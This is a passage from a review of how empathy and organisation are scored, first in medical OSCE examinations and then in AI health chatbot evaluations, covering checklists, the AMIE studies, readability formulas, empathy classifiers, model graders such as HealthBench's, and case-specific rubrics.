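Adding items can also distract the examiner. In *How not to put the O into an OSCE*, Wilkinson (2018) describes running an examination in which correlations between paired examiners ranged from 0.37 to 0.90. He introduced more checklists, but agreement didn't improve and may have got worse. Examiners complained that they hardly had time to look at the student. His team then turned the checklists into short reminders of what to look for and let examiners give overall ratings, after which reliability rose. This is one organiser's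 account, and the examination changed in other ways over the years. Wilkinson concludes more broadly that reliability comes from combining many observations rather than from making each one more detailed.

### Rating empathy and coherence separately

An overall rating can consist of several scores. The form that Hodges and McIlroy tested in 2003 has four five-point scales: response to the patient's feelings and needs, coherence of the interview, verbal expression and non-verbal expression. In the German version described in *Workplace-based assessment of communication skills*, a student gets 1 for empathy for ignoring obvious cues or responding to them inappropriately, and 5 for consistently responding with understanding.

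Hodges and McIlroy used the form at ten stations with 19 third-year and 38 fourth-year medical students. The fourth-year students scored significantly higher on coherence and verbal expression but not on empathy. Perhaps another year of training improved the students' organisation more than their empathy, or perhaps the empathy scale was less sensitive.

The *OSCE Global Rating Scale* from Schulich, a Canadian medical school, describes four levels of "Organization, Logic, and Flow". A candidate at the lowest level rambles, and one at the next level follows a formula with little flexibility. The highest level requires the candidate to be concise and flexible as well as organised. A chatbot that answered every question under the same five headings might be orderly but too inflexible to reach the highest level.

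Examiners using the Schulich form choose the level at which the candidate showed most of their competence, whereas OMNI's assessors base their judgement on the most serious limitation. The Schulich form also has space for comments and a list of possible weaknesses, including organisation, so candidates can get more feedback than a number.

### The case for checklists

Wood and Pugh (2019) call the claim that checklists miss growing expertise a "doctrine", and point out that it rests mainly on one study with two psychiatry stations. They tested the claim on internal medicine residents in their first four years of training. Only one of 27 stations had ratings that rose with training and checklist scores that did not. In 13 stations, both rose equally. However, the most senior candidates were trainees, so checklist scores could still fall among experienced doctors.

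A systematic review by Ilgen and colleagues (2015) also found checklists better than their reputation. It covered 45 studies that used both checklists and overall ratings to score performance in simulations. The two kinds of score correlated at 0.76, and examiners agreed with one another about as closely on checklists (0.81) as on overall ratings (0.78). Overall ratings were more consistent from station to station (0.80, against 0.69 for checklists). Thirty of the studies concerned surgery or endoscopy, so the review is weaker evidence about conversations.

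The correlation between checklist scores and overall ratings was far lower, at 0.19, in *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, a study of 144 participants on an emergency care course. The checklist was also the least reliable measure. Overall ratings correlated at 0.85 with a nine-item scale of competencies, perhaps because examiners recognised real competence on both forms, or because a good general impression raised every score. The same doubt applies to overall ratings in Ilgen and colleagues' review, where items on the same form agreed very closely (0.92, compared with 0.66 for checklists).

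Homer, Fuller and Hallam (2020) argue in *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE* that critics often have an outdated kind of checklist in mind. At their UK medical school, a checklist typically has about 13 items. Some cover essential actions, while others group several behaviours into one judgement, such as how well the candidate made a decision. Important items carry more points, and candidates can earn partial credit.

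To test the effect of this scoring, Homer and colleagues re-marked a final-year examination of about 260 students with a simpler scheme. The pass/fail decision changed for eight students, or 3%. If a tenth of the year was borderline, that is about 30% of the students near the pass mark. The original scores tracked examiners' overall grades more closely than the simpler scores did. The simpler scheme removed the unequal points and the partial credit together, so it is unclear which mattered more. HealthBench has unequal points but no partial credit within a criterion.

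New examiners can also learn to apply a checklist more easily than a standard for a good consultation, and a school can show a failed candidate which steps were missing. Regehr and colleagues recommended overall ratings only when experts give them, which makes them expensive. A non-expert, or a tired expert, may reward confidence and fluency rather than a good consultation. *A Comparison of Checklist and Domain-Based Ratings* concludes that no method is best for every examination and that the choice depends on the trainees' level, the skills being tested and the available resources.

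### AMIE's staged consultations

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a language model trained to interview patients and suggest diagnoses. Tu and colleagues compared it with 20 primary care physicians in 149 scenarios from Canada, India and the UK. For each scenario, an actor held two text conversations of up to 20 minutes, one with AMIE and one with a physician, in random order and without knowing which was which. Afterwards, AMIE and the physician each listed possible diagnoses and proposed a plan.

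The actors rated both conversations. A specialist in the relevant field, from a pool of 23, also rated the conversations, as well as the diagnoses and plans. Their forms drew on three main sources. The first is PACES (Practical Assessment of Clinical Examination Skills), a Royal College of Physicians examination in the UK. The second is PCCBP (Patient-Centered Communication Best Practice), which comes from a review of good communication in medical interviews. The third is a questionnaire that the UK's General Medical Council offers doctors for collecting patient feedback.

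| Source | Items closest to empathy | Items closest to organisation |
|---|---|---|
| PACES | How empathic the doctor was, from 1 to 5 (specialists and actors) | How well structured the explanation was, from 1 to 5 (specialists) |
| PCCBP | Fostering a relationship: one rating from specialists, several yes-or-no items from actors | Part of "providing information", alongside emphasising key messages and avoiding jargon (specialists) |
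| General Medical Council questionnaire | Making the patient feel at ease, listening (actors) | None |

PACES has separate scores for structure and clarity, where clarity means avoiding jargon. PCCBP combines the two approaches used in medical schools, checklists and overall judgements. Specialists gave one overall judgement of how well the doctor built a relationship with the patient, while the actors playing the patients used a checklist of behaviours, such as greeting the patient appropriately and showing interest in them as a person.

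Specialists rated AMIE significantly higher than the physicians on 28 of 32 items, and actors did so on 24 of 26. (In the later journal version, with 159 scenarios, the counts rose to 30 and 25.) AMIE also listed the correct diagnosis more often. Specialists found no significant difference on the other four items, which included avoiding inappropriate treatment, recommending suitable escalation and not inventing information. Those items matter more for safety than most of the 28, so the count makes AMIE's lead look broader than it was.

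A general impression may explain some of that lead. Specialists rated AMIE higher for how it took each part of the patient's history. Yet when Tu and colleagues gave AMIE the transcripts of the physicians' conversations, it diagnosed the cases about as accurately as from its own. They concluded that AMIE and the physicians were about equally good at gathering information. The PACES items ask whether the doctor took the history in a thorough, systematic and fluent manner, so a polished style could raise the score without producing any more useful information. (A model judged the diagnoses in this comparison.)

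Tu and colleagues suggest that AMIE's longer, better-structured messages may partly explain its empathy scores, because readers could take them as a sign that the writer had spent more time. Its distinctive style also weakened the blinding. AMIE had received much more coaching than the physicians, who were not used to live text chat and had only two practice sessions. Its training included feedback on empathy and professionalism, and it revised each draft to show empathy and use a clear format before sending it.

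A later study suggests that the text format probably disadvantaged the physicians as well. In *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026), actors rated a video version of AMIE, a text version, and physicians on video. For making the patient feel at ease, AMIE scored 0.84 out of 1 on video and 0.76 by text, and the physicians scored 0.82. The video version scored significantly higher than the text version but not significantly higher than the physicians. It also didn't score significantly higher than the physicians for politeness or listening, though it did for assessing the patient's condition. The study didn't include physicians using text, so it can't show how much of their earlier deficit came from typing.

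Google has also changed the scales to suit new tasks. *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) let actors upload skin photographs, test results and heart tracings, and added a rubric for scoring how well AMIE and the physicians used them.

### AMIE with real patients

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE in a Boston primary care clinic. One hundred patients texted with it up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A physician watched each conversation and could stop it on safety grounds, but never had to. Among the 98 patients who kept their appointments, AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one for 90%, and its first suggestion was right for 56%.

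Patients reported high satisfaction, and their attitudes to AI became more favourable. They rated AMIE with the General Medical Council questionnaire and parts of PACES and PCCBP, so the scales do work outside a simulation. But patients did not rate a physician's conversation for comparison. The supervising physician also spoke to each patient before the patient gave the ratings, and could correct errors and address concerns, so some of the satisfaction may be due to the physician.

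The clinic had already screened out emergencies and the researchers excluded mental health complaints, so many of the conversations in which empathy matters most were missing.

Eight physicians then compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those of the clinicians who saw the patients, without knowing which were AMIE's. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans, but rated the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective. To hide the source, Brodeur and colleagues cut both lists of diagnoses to the same length and had a model rewrite the plans in a standard template. The ratings therefore could not reflect how well AMIE or the clinicians had organised their plans.

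### What carries over to written answers

Checklists reward both students and chatbots for thoroughness, but the incentive is stronger for chatbots because a model can add a paragraph with almost no extra time, while a candidate with 15 minutes has to give something up to ask another question. Medical schools also limit coaching by keeping their checklists secret. Homer and colleagues, for example, note that their scoring sheets belong to a secure bank. Developers, however, can train models directly on HealthBench's criteria.

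Wilkinson's advice about combining many observations should also apply to AI health answers. A developer with limited clinician time might learn more from ratings of another 50 answers than from extra criteria for the answers already rated. His examiners' complaint that they had no time to look at the student matters less here, because someone rating a written answer can reread it.

Omissions are harder to compare between interviews and written answers. An experienced doctor may skip a question because the patient's earlier answers made it unnecessary, without harming the patient. If a written answer omits a warning sign, the reader may never learn about it, even if there was a good reason to omit it. A low checklist score is therefore more likely to indicate a real fault in a written answer than in an expert's interview.

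The scales for empathy and organisation apply only partly to written answers. Non-verbal expression, one of the four scales on Hodges and McIlroy's form, does not exist in text. Raters can judge whether a single reply responds to feelings the patient has already expressed, but not whether the writer would notice a hint midway through a conversation. Coherence in an interview depends largely on whether each question follows from the last answer, while in a written reply it depends largely on whether the reader finds the important points in a useful order.

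Examination researchers could also test a scoring method by checking whether scores rose with years of training. Chatbots have no equivalent to years of training, and a newer model may score higher only because its developers trained it on similar criteria. A closer test would be to have students and experienced clinicians write answers to the same patients' messages, then see which rubric ranks the clinicians above the students.

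## Automatic scoring of tone, readability and clinical criteria

A research team can rate only as many answers as its clinicians have time to read. Software can score thousands cheaply, with methods ranging from formulas that count syllables to language models that apply a rubric. The formulas measure almost nothing about empathy or organisation. Language models can assess both, but only when the rubric includes them, and their accuracy seems to depend a good deal on how the criterion is worded.

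### Readability formulas

The Flesch-Kincaid grade level estimates how many years of US schooling a reader needs to understand a text:

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

Suppose a chatbot tells someone with chest pain, "Call an ambulance now. Your symptoms could mean a heart attack. Muscle strain and heartburn can both cause chest pain." This answer has 20 words, three sentences and 26 syllables. Its Flesch-Kincaid grade is 0.39 × 6.67 + 11.8 × 1.3 − 15.59, or 2.35, which means a child in second grade should be able to read it.

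If the order is reversed, the answer begins with muscle strain and ends with the ambulance, but the grade is still 2.35 because the formula uses only totals, which don't depend on order. The formula doesn't measure tone either. "You were right to ask" and "You were wrong to ask" have the same number of words and syllables. The Gunning Fog Index, another common formula, combines sentence length with the share of complex words and has the same limits.

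Readability formulas are useful for showing that chatbots often write above the reading level recommended for health information. Jafarnia, Haff and colleagues (2026), in *Quality, Empathy, and Readability of AI Chatbot Responses to the Survivorship Needs*, collected 75 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini to questions written from the perspective of young people with melanoma. The answers had an average reading grade of 11.8, close to the end of US high school.

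Two medical students also rated the empathy of these answers. ChatGPT's answers about what happens after treatment had a grade of 12.6 and averaged 6.2 out of 10 for emotional responsiveness. Its answers about genetics were easier to read, at 10.8, but averaged only 4.3. Across all three chatbots, the answers about fear of the cancer spreading were both the most readable and among the most empathetic. The subject may explain both results, since a question about fear invites sympathy and needs few technical terms. (The figures for Copilot and Gemini need caution, because the paper prints identical empathy averages for them on four of the five questions, which looks like a copying error.)

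Instructions to a model can also change its tone and reading level together. In *Can "AI" be a Doctor?*, Barone, Di Serio and colleagues (2026) asked several models 50 questions from US government health websites. GPT-5's answers had an average reading grade of 16.9, compared with 11.5 for the websites' expert answers. When GPT-5 was told to write with more empathy, its average fell to 10.0. A developer who tracked only the reading grade would see a large improvement, but wouldn't know whether the answers were kinder or gave urgent advice sooner.

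### Sentiment and empathy classifiers

Barone and colleagues scored sentiment with a classifier, a model that learns from labelled examples to sort text into categories, in this case from very negative to very positive. It labelled 37% of the experts' website answers very negative and none positive. The very negative share was 82% for answers that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote without special instructions. The researchers attribute this to Claude's cautious, hedged replies when a question lacked context.

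Patients who rated the same answers gave Claude's an average of 3.1 for emotional tone, compared with 2.3 for both the experts' and GPT-5's, even though the classifier had labelled 40% of GPT-5's answers very negative and about twice that share of Claude's. Sentiment is evidently a poor measure of empathy in health answers, which often have to mention pain, risk and uncertainty.

The researchers also used a classifier that recognises 28 emotions, including caring. On questions from an online consultation service, caring was the main emotion in 92% of GPT-5's answers and 33% of the physicians'. This agrees with the blinded comparisons in which chatbots sounded warmer. But because the label applies to nearly all of GPT-5's answers, it can't distinguish thoughtful answers from formulaic ones.

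Shehab, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy and empathy of AI-based conversational chatbots in response to temporomandibular dysfunction*, tested a classifier designed specifically to rate empathy. They asked three chatbots 14 questions about disorders of the jaw joint and chewing muscles. Eight dental specialists rated each of the 42 answers as not empathetic (0), empathetic (1) or highly empathetic (2). The researchers then trained BERT, an older and much smaller kind of language model, on about 10,000 pairs of posts and replies from online mental health platforms, which people had labelled for empathy.

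The specialists' median rating was 1 for 27 answers, and the classifier gave 23 of these a 0. It also gave a 0 to one of the three answers that the specialists rated 2. Disagreement among the specialists may explain some of the mismatches, since their reliability was only moderate (an intraclass correlation of 0.62) and they had no training session beforehand. But random disagreement should produce errors in both directions, and every mismatch the paper lists is an underestimate by the classifier.

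Among the example sentences, the classifier gave a 2 to one beginning "I'm sorry to hear about your TMD diagnosis" but a 0 to one that acknowledged how frustrating the condition can be and pointed out that many treatments help. It gave a 1 to a warning that orthodontic treatment might not be a cure, although the warning expresses little sympathy. Shehab and colleagues think the classifier probably detects explicit markers, such as keywords, and misses subtler cues. They also note that the training labels did not cover reassurance, which the specialists may have credited.

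The classifier couldn't assess organisation either, because the researchers split every answer into sentences and scored each one separately, without information about its position in the answer.

### How a model grader works

A model grader receives a prompt containing written instructions and the whole answer in its original order. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 health studies that used model graders, 132 of which relied on such prompts. For a checklist rubric, the prompt might contain the user's message, the chatbot's answer, one criterion and a required format for the verdict.

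In the chest pain example, the criterion could be "tells her to call an ambulance in the first two sentences". The grader would return a short explanation and either "met" or "not met". Researchers can also define each score, give the grader examples that people have already scored, or ask for the explanation before the verdict. Eighteen of the studies combined several verdicts from different models or repeated runs. Six supplied reference material, such as clinical guidelines, for the grader to check answers against.

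An automatic grader can apply a criterion about order or tone. To test whether it does so as a clinician would, researchers have people score the same answers.

### HealthBench's check against physicians

OpenAI tested GPT-4.1, the grader for its HealthBench checklists, against 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. In each judgement, a physician decided whether an answer met one of HealthBench's 34 recurring criteria. Most cases were judged by two physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) later analysed these judgements.

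OpenAI reported the result as a macro F1 score. F1 measures how well a grader identifies one label, such as "met":

F1 = 2 × correct uses / (2 × correct uses + wrong uses + missed uses)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". *LiveMedBench* (2026), which follows the same procedure, explains that plain accuracy can mislead when one label is much more common. HealthBench's physicians chose "met" 77% of the time, so a grader that always answered "met" would have 77% accuracy. Its F1 would be 0.87 for "met" but 0 for "not met", giving a macro F1 of about 0.44, compared with 0.709 for GPT-4.1.

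That is clearly better than guessing the common label, but far from perfect agreement. Agreement ranged from 55% to 75% between physicians, and also between GPT-4.1 and physicians. Physicians disagreed with one another on 30.0% of cases about asking for missing context, 25.8% of those about emergency referrals and 19.2% of those about expressing uncertainty. A grader that matches physicians on emergency referrals is therefore matching people who often disagree about what makes a good referral.

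Differences in how strict physicians are explain little of this disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the physician's identity accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts and the criterion for 15.8%. Most of the rest depended on the particular case. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the user's message more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Clearer test conversations might help graders and physicians agree, although these flaws in the messages explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

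The check covered only the recurring criteria, not the thousands that physicians wrote for single conversations. Graders may find a specific criterion about a drug dose easier to apply than a general one, but the check can't confirm this. HealthBench also relies on a single grader, while *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, pairs GPT-5.1 with a smaller model that physicians helped to supervise.

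### Model graders in Rwanda

*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) reported much less favourable results from Rwanda. The study used questions that community health workers had written to simulate requests for clinical advice, with answers from five models and local clinicians. Six other Rwandan clinicians, working in two groups, rated the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria adapted from the Med-PaLM 2 rubric and discussed any scores that differed by more than one point. Five model graders then scored the answers with the same rubric.

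The researchers treated a grader as equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if its average score was almost certainly within 0.2 points of theirs. The table shows how many criteria met this test and how much the odds of a higher rating rose with each standard deviation of extra length.

| Rater | Criteria matched, of 11 | Main tendency | Odds ratio for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4 | Mixed | 2.57 |
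| MedGemma | 3 | Mixed | 1.11 |
| GPT-5 | 2 | Too harsh on 8 | 1.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | Too lenient on 8 | 3.38 |
| GPT-OSS | 0 | Mixed | 1.98 |
| Rwandan clinicians | Not applicable | Not applicable | 1.20 |

When a model grader scored the same answers again, agreement between its runs averaged a kappa of 0.90. Average kappa was 0.53 between pairs of different model graders and 0.32 between pairs of clinicians. Claude, the most expensive model grader, cost about 12 cents per answer, while each clinician's rating cost $9.17.

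But the graders agreed with one another far more than with the clinicians they were meant to stand in for, with whom their kappa averaged only 0.22. A grader can also pass the equivalence test by matching the clinicians' average score, even if it scores individual answers quite differently. A weighted combination of three graders matched the clinicians on five criteria, only one more than Claude alone.

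No grader matched the clinicians on potential demographic bias, meaning bias related to characteristics such as age, sex or ethnicity. Nearly all the graders gave every answer a perfect score, while the clinicians saw possible bias in some. The graders did not have this problem with the related criterion of whether an answer showed an understanding of the local context. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) recommends testing graders for bias separately, using cases that differ only in details such as race or gender. High overall agreement with experts could easily hide a grader's failure on a criterion that most answers meet.

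Williams and colleagues suggest that rubric design may explain why their results were so much worse than OpenAI's. HealthBench graders judge whether an answer meets a criterion, while theirs had to rate general qualities on a five-point scale. The two teams also defined success differently, and OpenAI's check did not require graders to know about health care in Rwanda. Williams's team deliberately kept its prompt simple, and thinks adding Rwandan guidelines or worked examples with reasons might narrow the gap. Developers have since released stronger models than the five the team tested.

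The clinicians' ratings are an imperfect standard too, so a grader that disagreed with them was not always wrong. Four of the six clinicians had only three years of experience, and as a group they strongly favoured answers written by people.

### Do graders judge facts better than feelings?

Reviews often report that model graders agree with clinicians more on concrete facts than on empathy or harm. Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Authority*, base this claim partly on a study by Diekmann and colleagues, in which five open models graded 1,080 answers to patients' questions. Three experts also labelled each answer, and the researchers treated the median label as correct.

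| Quality | Graders' average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Grammar | 99% |
| Agreement with scientific consensus | 98% |
| Bias | 97% |
| Inappropriate or incorrect content | 95% |
| Likelihood of harm | 79% |
| Extent of harm | 70% |
| Missing content | 68% |
| Empathy | 49% |

Some of the large gap between consensus and empathy may come from how rare certain labels were. If experts call 97% of answers unbiased, a grader that never reports bias will be 97% accurate. This could explain why the figure for bias is high here despite the failure in Rwanda. The result for consensus is more convincing because the researchers also wrote 35 plausible answers that contradicted the consensus, and the graders caught almost all of them.

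Missing content doesn't fit the pattern well. Whether an answer omits a warning sign is a factual question, but the graders did slightly worse on omissions than on either measure of harm. To find an omission, a grader needs to know what the answer should have contained, and a general rubric doesn't provide that information.

Results from other studies also don't divide neatly between factual and emotional criteria. In the review by Li and colleagues, agreement with experts ranged from 66% to 96%, and the lowest figure was for a factual task, matching biomedical terms to the right concepts. Correlations with expert scores were as low as 0.48 for one set of counselling responses but reached 0.94 on one part of a rubric for psychological safety. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a panel of model graders came within one point of clinicians 93% of the time on conversational quality and 79% of the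 time on clinical safety. The panel scored safety more strictly than clinicians did, by 0.95 points on average.

Clear categories seem to help automatic graders agree with physicians. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* describes a grader for patients' questions about surgery that used the same four-category framework as physicians and agreed with them 93.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.852.

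The strongest evidence that models can judge empathy comes from outside medicine. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) used 200 text conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another offered support. Three communication experts, three language models and a larger group of paid online workers rated the conversations on 21 qualities from four rubrics. Median agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.58 between pairs of experts and 0.60 between the experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The online workers were less reliable.

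The comparison slightly favours Gemini because the researchers measured it against the median of the three experts' ratings, which is a steadier target than a single expert. Still, Gemini came close to expert level on most of the qualities, and it tended to do worse where the experts disagreed.

Those disagreements show which parts of empathy are hard to score. Experts agreed well on whether a reply explored the other person's experience (kappa 0.76) or gave practical advice (0.77), since both are visible in the text. They agreed much less on whether a reply communicated an understanding of the person's feelings (0.29). That last figure comes from EPITOME, the rubric used to label the training data for the jaw study's classifier, so the classifier may have learned from unreliable labels.

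An AI grader can go wrong when it scores empathy as a general quality. *EmplifAI* (2026), a Japanese study, examined the medical dialogues on which Gemini 2.5 Flash and human raters disagreed most. Gemini had given full marks to replies that were polite, accurate and constructive, while the human raters had looked for replies that validated the patient's emotions. Because these were the most extreme cases, they show a kind of error but not how often it occurs.

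Together, the studies suggest that graders do better when a rubric divides empathy into behaviours that a reader can identify. In a study of online counselling described by Genovese and colleagues, more detailed scoring guidelines raised the graders' average correlation with human ratings by about 24%. GPT-4's correlation rose by 76% on whether the counsellor and client liked each other. But researchers can't use the criteria from Kumar and colleagues unchanged for health answers, because one of their rubrics treats unsolicited advice as a fault. A person who mentions chest pain in passing may need advice they did not ask for.

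### Preferences for length and format

Graders can also reward qualities that the criterion doesn't mention. In the Rwanda study, the prompt told the graders not to let length affect their scores, but Gemini still gave higher ratings to longer answers. If an answer of average length had a 50% chance of a rating above some point on the scale, one that was a standard deviation longer would have a 77% chance with Gemini (an odds ratio of 3.38) and a 55% chance with the clinicians. Even if longer answers deserve somewhat higher ratings, that wouldn't explain why length raised Gemini's ratings so much more than the clinicians'.

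The graders also penalised irrelevant content less than missing content. All except GPT-5 penalised it too little, though long-winded answers should lose marks for it. A rubric that combined omissions and padding into one completeness score would have hidden this difference.

Format can also affect scores. Li and colleagues describe graders that mistook clear organisation for completeness, rewarded fluent text despite factual errors, or took an assertive tone as a sign of expertise. So a grader may raise an answer's "completeness" score because it has neat headings, even if the rubric has no item for organisation. This fault differs from ignoring organisation, and it can favour an orderly-looking answer that still puts the urgent advice last.

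Evidence on how well graders score organisation is mixed. Genovese and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3-mini came close to physicians when it scored clinical summaries with PDSQI-9, the scale that has a separate item for organisation. The intraclass correlation was 0.818, but this covers the whole scale rather than the organisation item alone. The model took 22 seconds per summary, compared with about ten minutes for physicians. In another study of clinical summaries, cited by Li and colleagues, graders did poorly on coherence and redundancy.

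Researchers can reduce some of these preferences by showing two answers in both orders, hiding which model wrote them, limiting their length or combining graders from different companies. These steps do not add criteria that are missing from the rubric.

### Applying one criterion to thousands of answers

At the prices in the Rwanda study, rating 5,000 answers once each would cost about $46,000 with clinicians and $600 with Claude. A developer using Claude could afford to repeat the test after every change to a chatbot, which few teams could do with clinicians.

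The larger sample makes the average score more precise, but it doesn't correct for what the rubric omits. If no criterion covers the order of information, even a grader that applies the rubric perfectly will miss any buried warnings in the 5,000 answers. Adding such a criterion would help only if the grader applied it reliably, so its scores on each new criterion should be checked against human ratings.

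Clinicians may scrutinise communication criteria less than clinical ones. When clinicians reviewed model-written criteria for *CLR-voyance* (2026), they revised some on accuracy and completeness but did not reword any on communication quality. The communication criteria may have needed no changes, or the clinicians may have paid more attention to the medical content.

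## General rubrics or specialised ones: what the tests show

A criterion about order or tone helps only if it suits the answers being scored. Acknowledging fear matters in a reply about chest pain, but hardly at all in a reply to a pharmacist who asks about tablet strengths. Some researchers conclude that each clinical task, specialty, patient group or health system needs its own specialised rubric. The narrowest kind is the case-specific rubric.

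### The argument for specialised rubrics

The argument has four steps, some better supported than others.

1. The qualities that matter differ by task, patient and setting. The evidence for this is good. For example, a specific drug dose can earn an answer points when the reader is a doctor and count as a fault when the reader is a stranger asking about depression.
2. A general rubric has to merge or omit some of these qualities. Existing general rubrics do both, but it is an assumption that they must. A broad criterion such as "emphasises urgent advice" lets the rater decide what is urgent in each case.
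3. The score can therefore mislead, especially where the stakes are highest. Misleading scores are easy to find, but it is an assumption that they are more common or more serious in high-stakes cases.
4. A specialised rubric would mislead less. This step is easy to overlook, and it needs its own test because a specialised rubric can have gaps too.

Broad criteria also tend to be vague. Dhole and colleagues note that raters may interpret vague criteria inconsistently or fall back on an overall impression. A general instrument can also fail in a new setting. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) reports almost no agreement between raters who used PDQI-9, the scale for clinical notes, in an emergency department.

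### Broad and narrow criteria on the same answers

Dhole (2026), in *RubricRAG*, compared rubrics of different breadth on HealthBench conversations. Several models from the Qwen family scored a good and a bad answer to each question in four ways:

- without a rubric
- with five broad criteria, one for each HealthBench axis
- with 37 criteria shared by many conversations
- with the physicians' own criteria for that conversation

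The models picked the good answer most often when they used the case-specific criteria. They often marked both answers as meeting the broader criteria, which produced ties.

This result is less impressive because of how the bad answers were written. Physicians wrote the good answers, but a model wrote the bad ones by following rubrics for other, randomly chosen questions. For a question about chest pain, it might have tried to meet criteria about travel vaccines. An answer like that is easy to catch with case-specific criteria, but might be missed with a broad question about accuracy. Chatbots' real mistakes are usually subtler, so case-specific criteria probably have a smaller advantage in ordinary use.

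### The study of 823 encounters

Shah and colleagues tested case-specific rubrics on clinical notes, not answers to patients. The notes came from Hyperscribe, a system that listens to a consultation and updates the patient's record. Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe, funded the study and employs four of its authors.

Twenty clinicians wrote 1,646 rubrics, two for each of 823 cases (736 from real consultations and 87 synthetic). For each case, a clinician compared three to five versions of the note, chose the best and the worst, and wrote weighted criteria, typically five. A model then scored these two notes three times each against the rubric. The researchers accepted the rubric only if the lowest score for the best note was higher than the highest score for the worst note.

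Suppose the best note scored 80, 76 and 78, and the worst scored 40, 55 and 75. The rubric would pass because the best note's lowest score, 76, is higher than the worst note's highest, 75. If any of the worst note's scores had been 77, the rubric would have failed.

This rule tests whether the written criteria reproduce a judgement the clinician has already made, which rater agreement does not test. Of the 5,797 rubrics created, only 3,060 passed, which suggests that clinicians often struggled to express their own preferences as criteria.

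With the accepted rubrics, the best notes outscored the worst by a median of 83 percentage points. The acceptance rule partly guaranteed this gap, because it excluded rubrics that failed to separate the best note from the worst. The clinicians had also seen both notes before writing their criteria.

In a survey after the study, the clinicians said patients' emotional content was one of the hardest things to turn into criteria, so writing a rubric for a single case doesn't make empathy easy to score.

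### Rubrics written by models

The researchers also had OpenAI's o3 write one rubric for each case. They then used the clinicians' and o3's rubrics to rank ten notes per case from each of seven versions of Hyperscribe. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). Ten notes form 45 pairs. If two rubrics put 32 pairs in the same order and 13 in opposite orders, tau is (32 − 13) / 45, or 0.42.

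| Versions of Hyperscribe | Median tau, two clinicians' rubrics | Median tau, a clinician's rubric and o3's |
|---|---|---|
| First four | 0.47 to 0.57 | 0.34 to 0.44 |
| Last three | 0.38 to 0.43 | 0.42 to 0.46 |

For the last three versions, o3's rubrics agreed with a clinician's rubrics at least as well as another clinician's did. Shah and colleagues attribute this partly to a ceiling effect. Newer underlying models had improved the notes, median scores had risen from about 84% to 95%, and the remaining differences were harder to rank. They also credit an improvement in o3's rubrics. But o3 wrote only one rubric per case, so the rubrics apparently stayed the same while the notes changed. The later notes may have differed in ways that o3's criteria happened to capture.

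The two clinicians' rubrics for the same case never agreed closely, so a case-specific rubric reflects its author's priorities as well as the patient's needs.

Clinicians spent about 18 minutes on each accepted rubric, which cost $29.50 at $100 an hour. If all their hours are counted, each of the 1,646 rubrics in the final set cost about $56. A rubric from o3 cost about two cents. Shah and colleagues recommend using both kinds, and warn that two rubrics can rank notes identically while emphasising different clinical qualities.

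Other evidence on model-written rubrics is mixed. Dhole asked a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, to write criteria for HealthBench questions and found that they matched the physicians' criteria poorly. Showing the model physicians' rubrics for 20 similar questions brought its criteria closer to the physicians' and made them better at identifying good answers. Existing expert rubrics can therefore make new ones cheaper to write, but the model may copy their omissions.

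Model-written criteria can also emphasise the same qualities as the general rubrics they are meant to improve on. A small model wrote the 16,702 criteria in *LiveMedBench*, and 76% of them concern accuracy or completeness, leaving less than a quarter for everything else, including communication.

### HealthBench in Japan

Health systems differ in their medicines, services and customs, so Hisada, Endo and colleagues (2025) tested how well HealthBench fits Japan. In *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark*, they translated all 5,000 conversations into Japanese and scored the answers with the original English criteria. GPT-4.1's overall score fell from 0.479 in English to 0.446 in Japanese. Its score for instruction following fell much further, from 0.631 to 0.395, and its score for accuracy fell from 0.604 to 0.536.

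The researchers then had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judge whether HealthBench's content suited Japan.

| Judgement | Conversations | Rubric criteria, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable as written | 4,106 | 1,956 |
| Needs adjusting | 716 | 2,855 |
| Unsuitable | 133 | 189 |

Hisada and colleagues conclude that about 17% of HealthBench's conversations and over 60% of its criteria need changes or do not fit. But their counts for criteria add up to exactly 5,000, the number of conversations, while HealthBench has nearly 49,000 criteria. Gemini probably gave one label to each conversation's whole rubric. If so, a rubric with ten criteria would be labelled as needing changes even if only one of them named a US telephone hotline, and the share of individual criteria that don't fit could be far below 60%. No Japanese doctors checked the labels.

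The individual examples are more persuasive. One criterion concerned using clobetasol, a strong steroid, on the scalp for up to ten nights without a dermatologist's supervision. The drug is prescription-only in Japan. In another example, a person newly diagnosed with diabetes asked what to eat, and GPT-4.1 suggested foods including fish, tofu and natto (fermented soybeans). The grader failed the answer partly because it didn't mention foods such as cottage cheese and Greek yogurt, but also because it didn't explicitly advise eating more protein to feel full.

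These examples support the claim that good answers differ between countries, but they are weak evidence for using narrow criteria. HealthBench's rubrics are already case-specific, and the diabetes criterion fitted Japan badly because it was so detailed. A general criterion such as "suggests suitable sources of protein" would probably have accepted tofu and natto.

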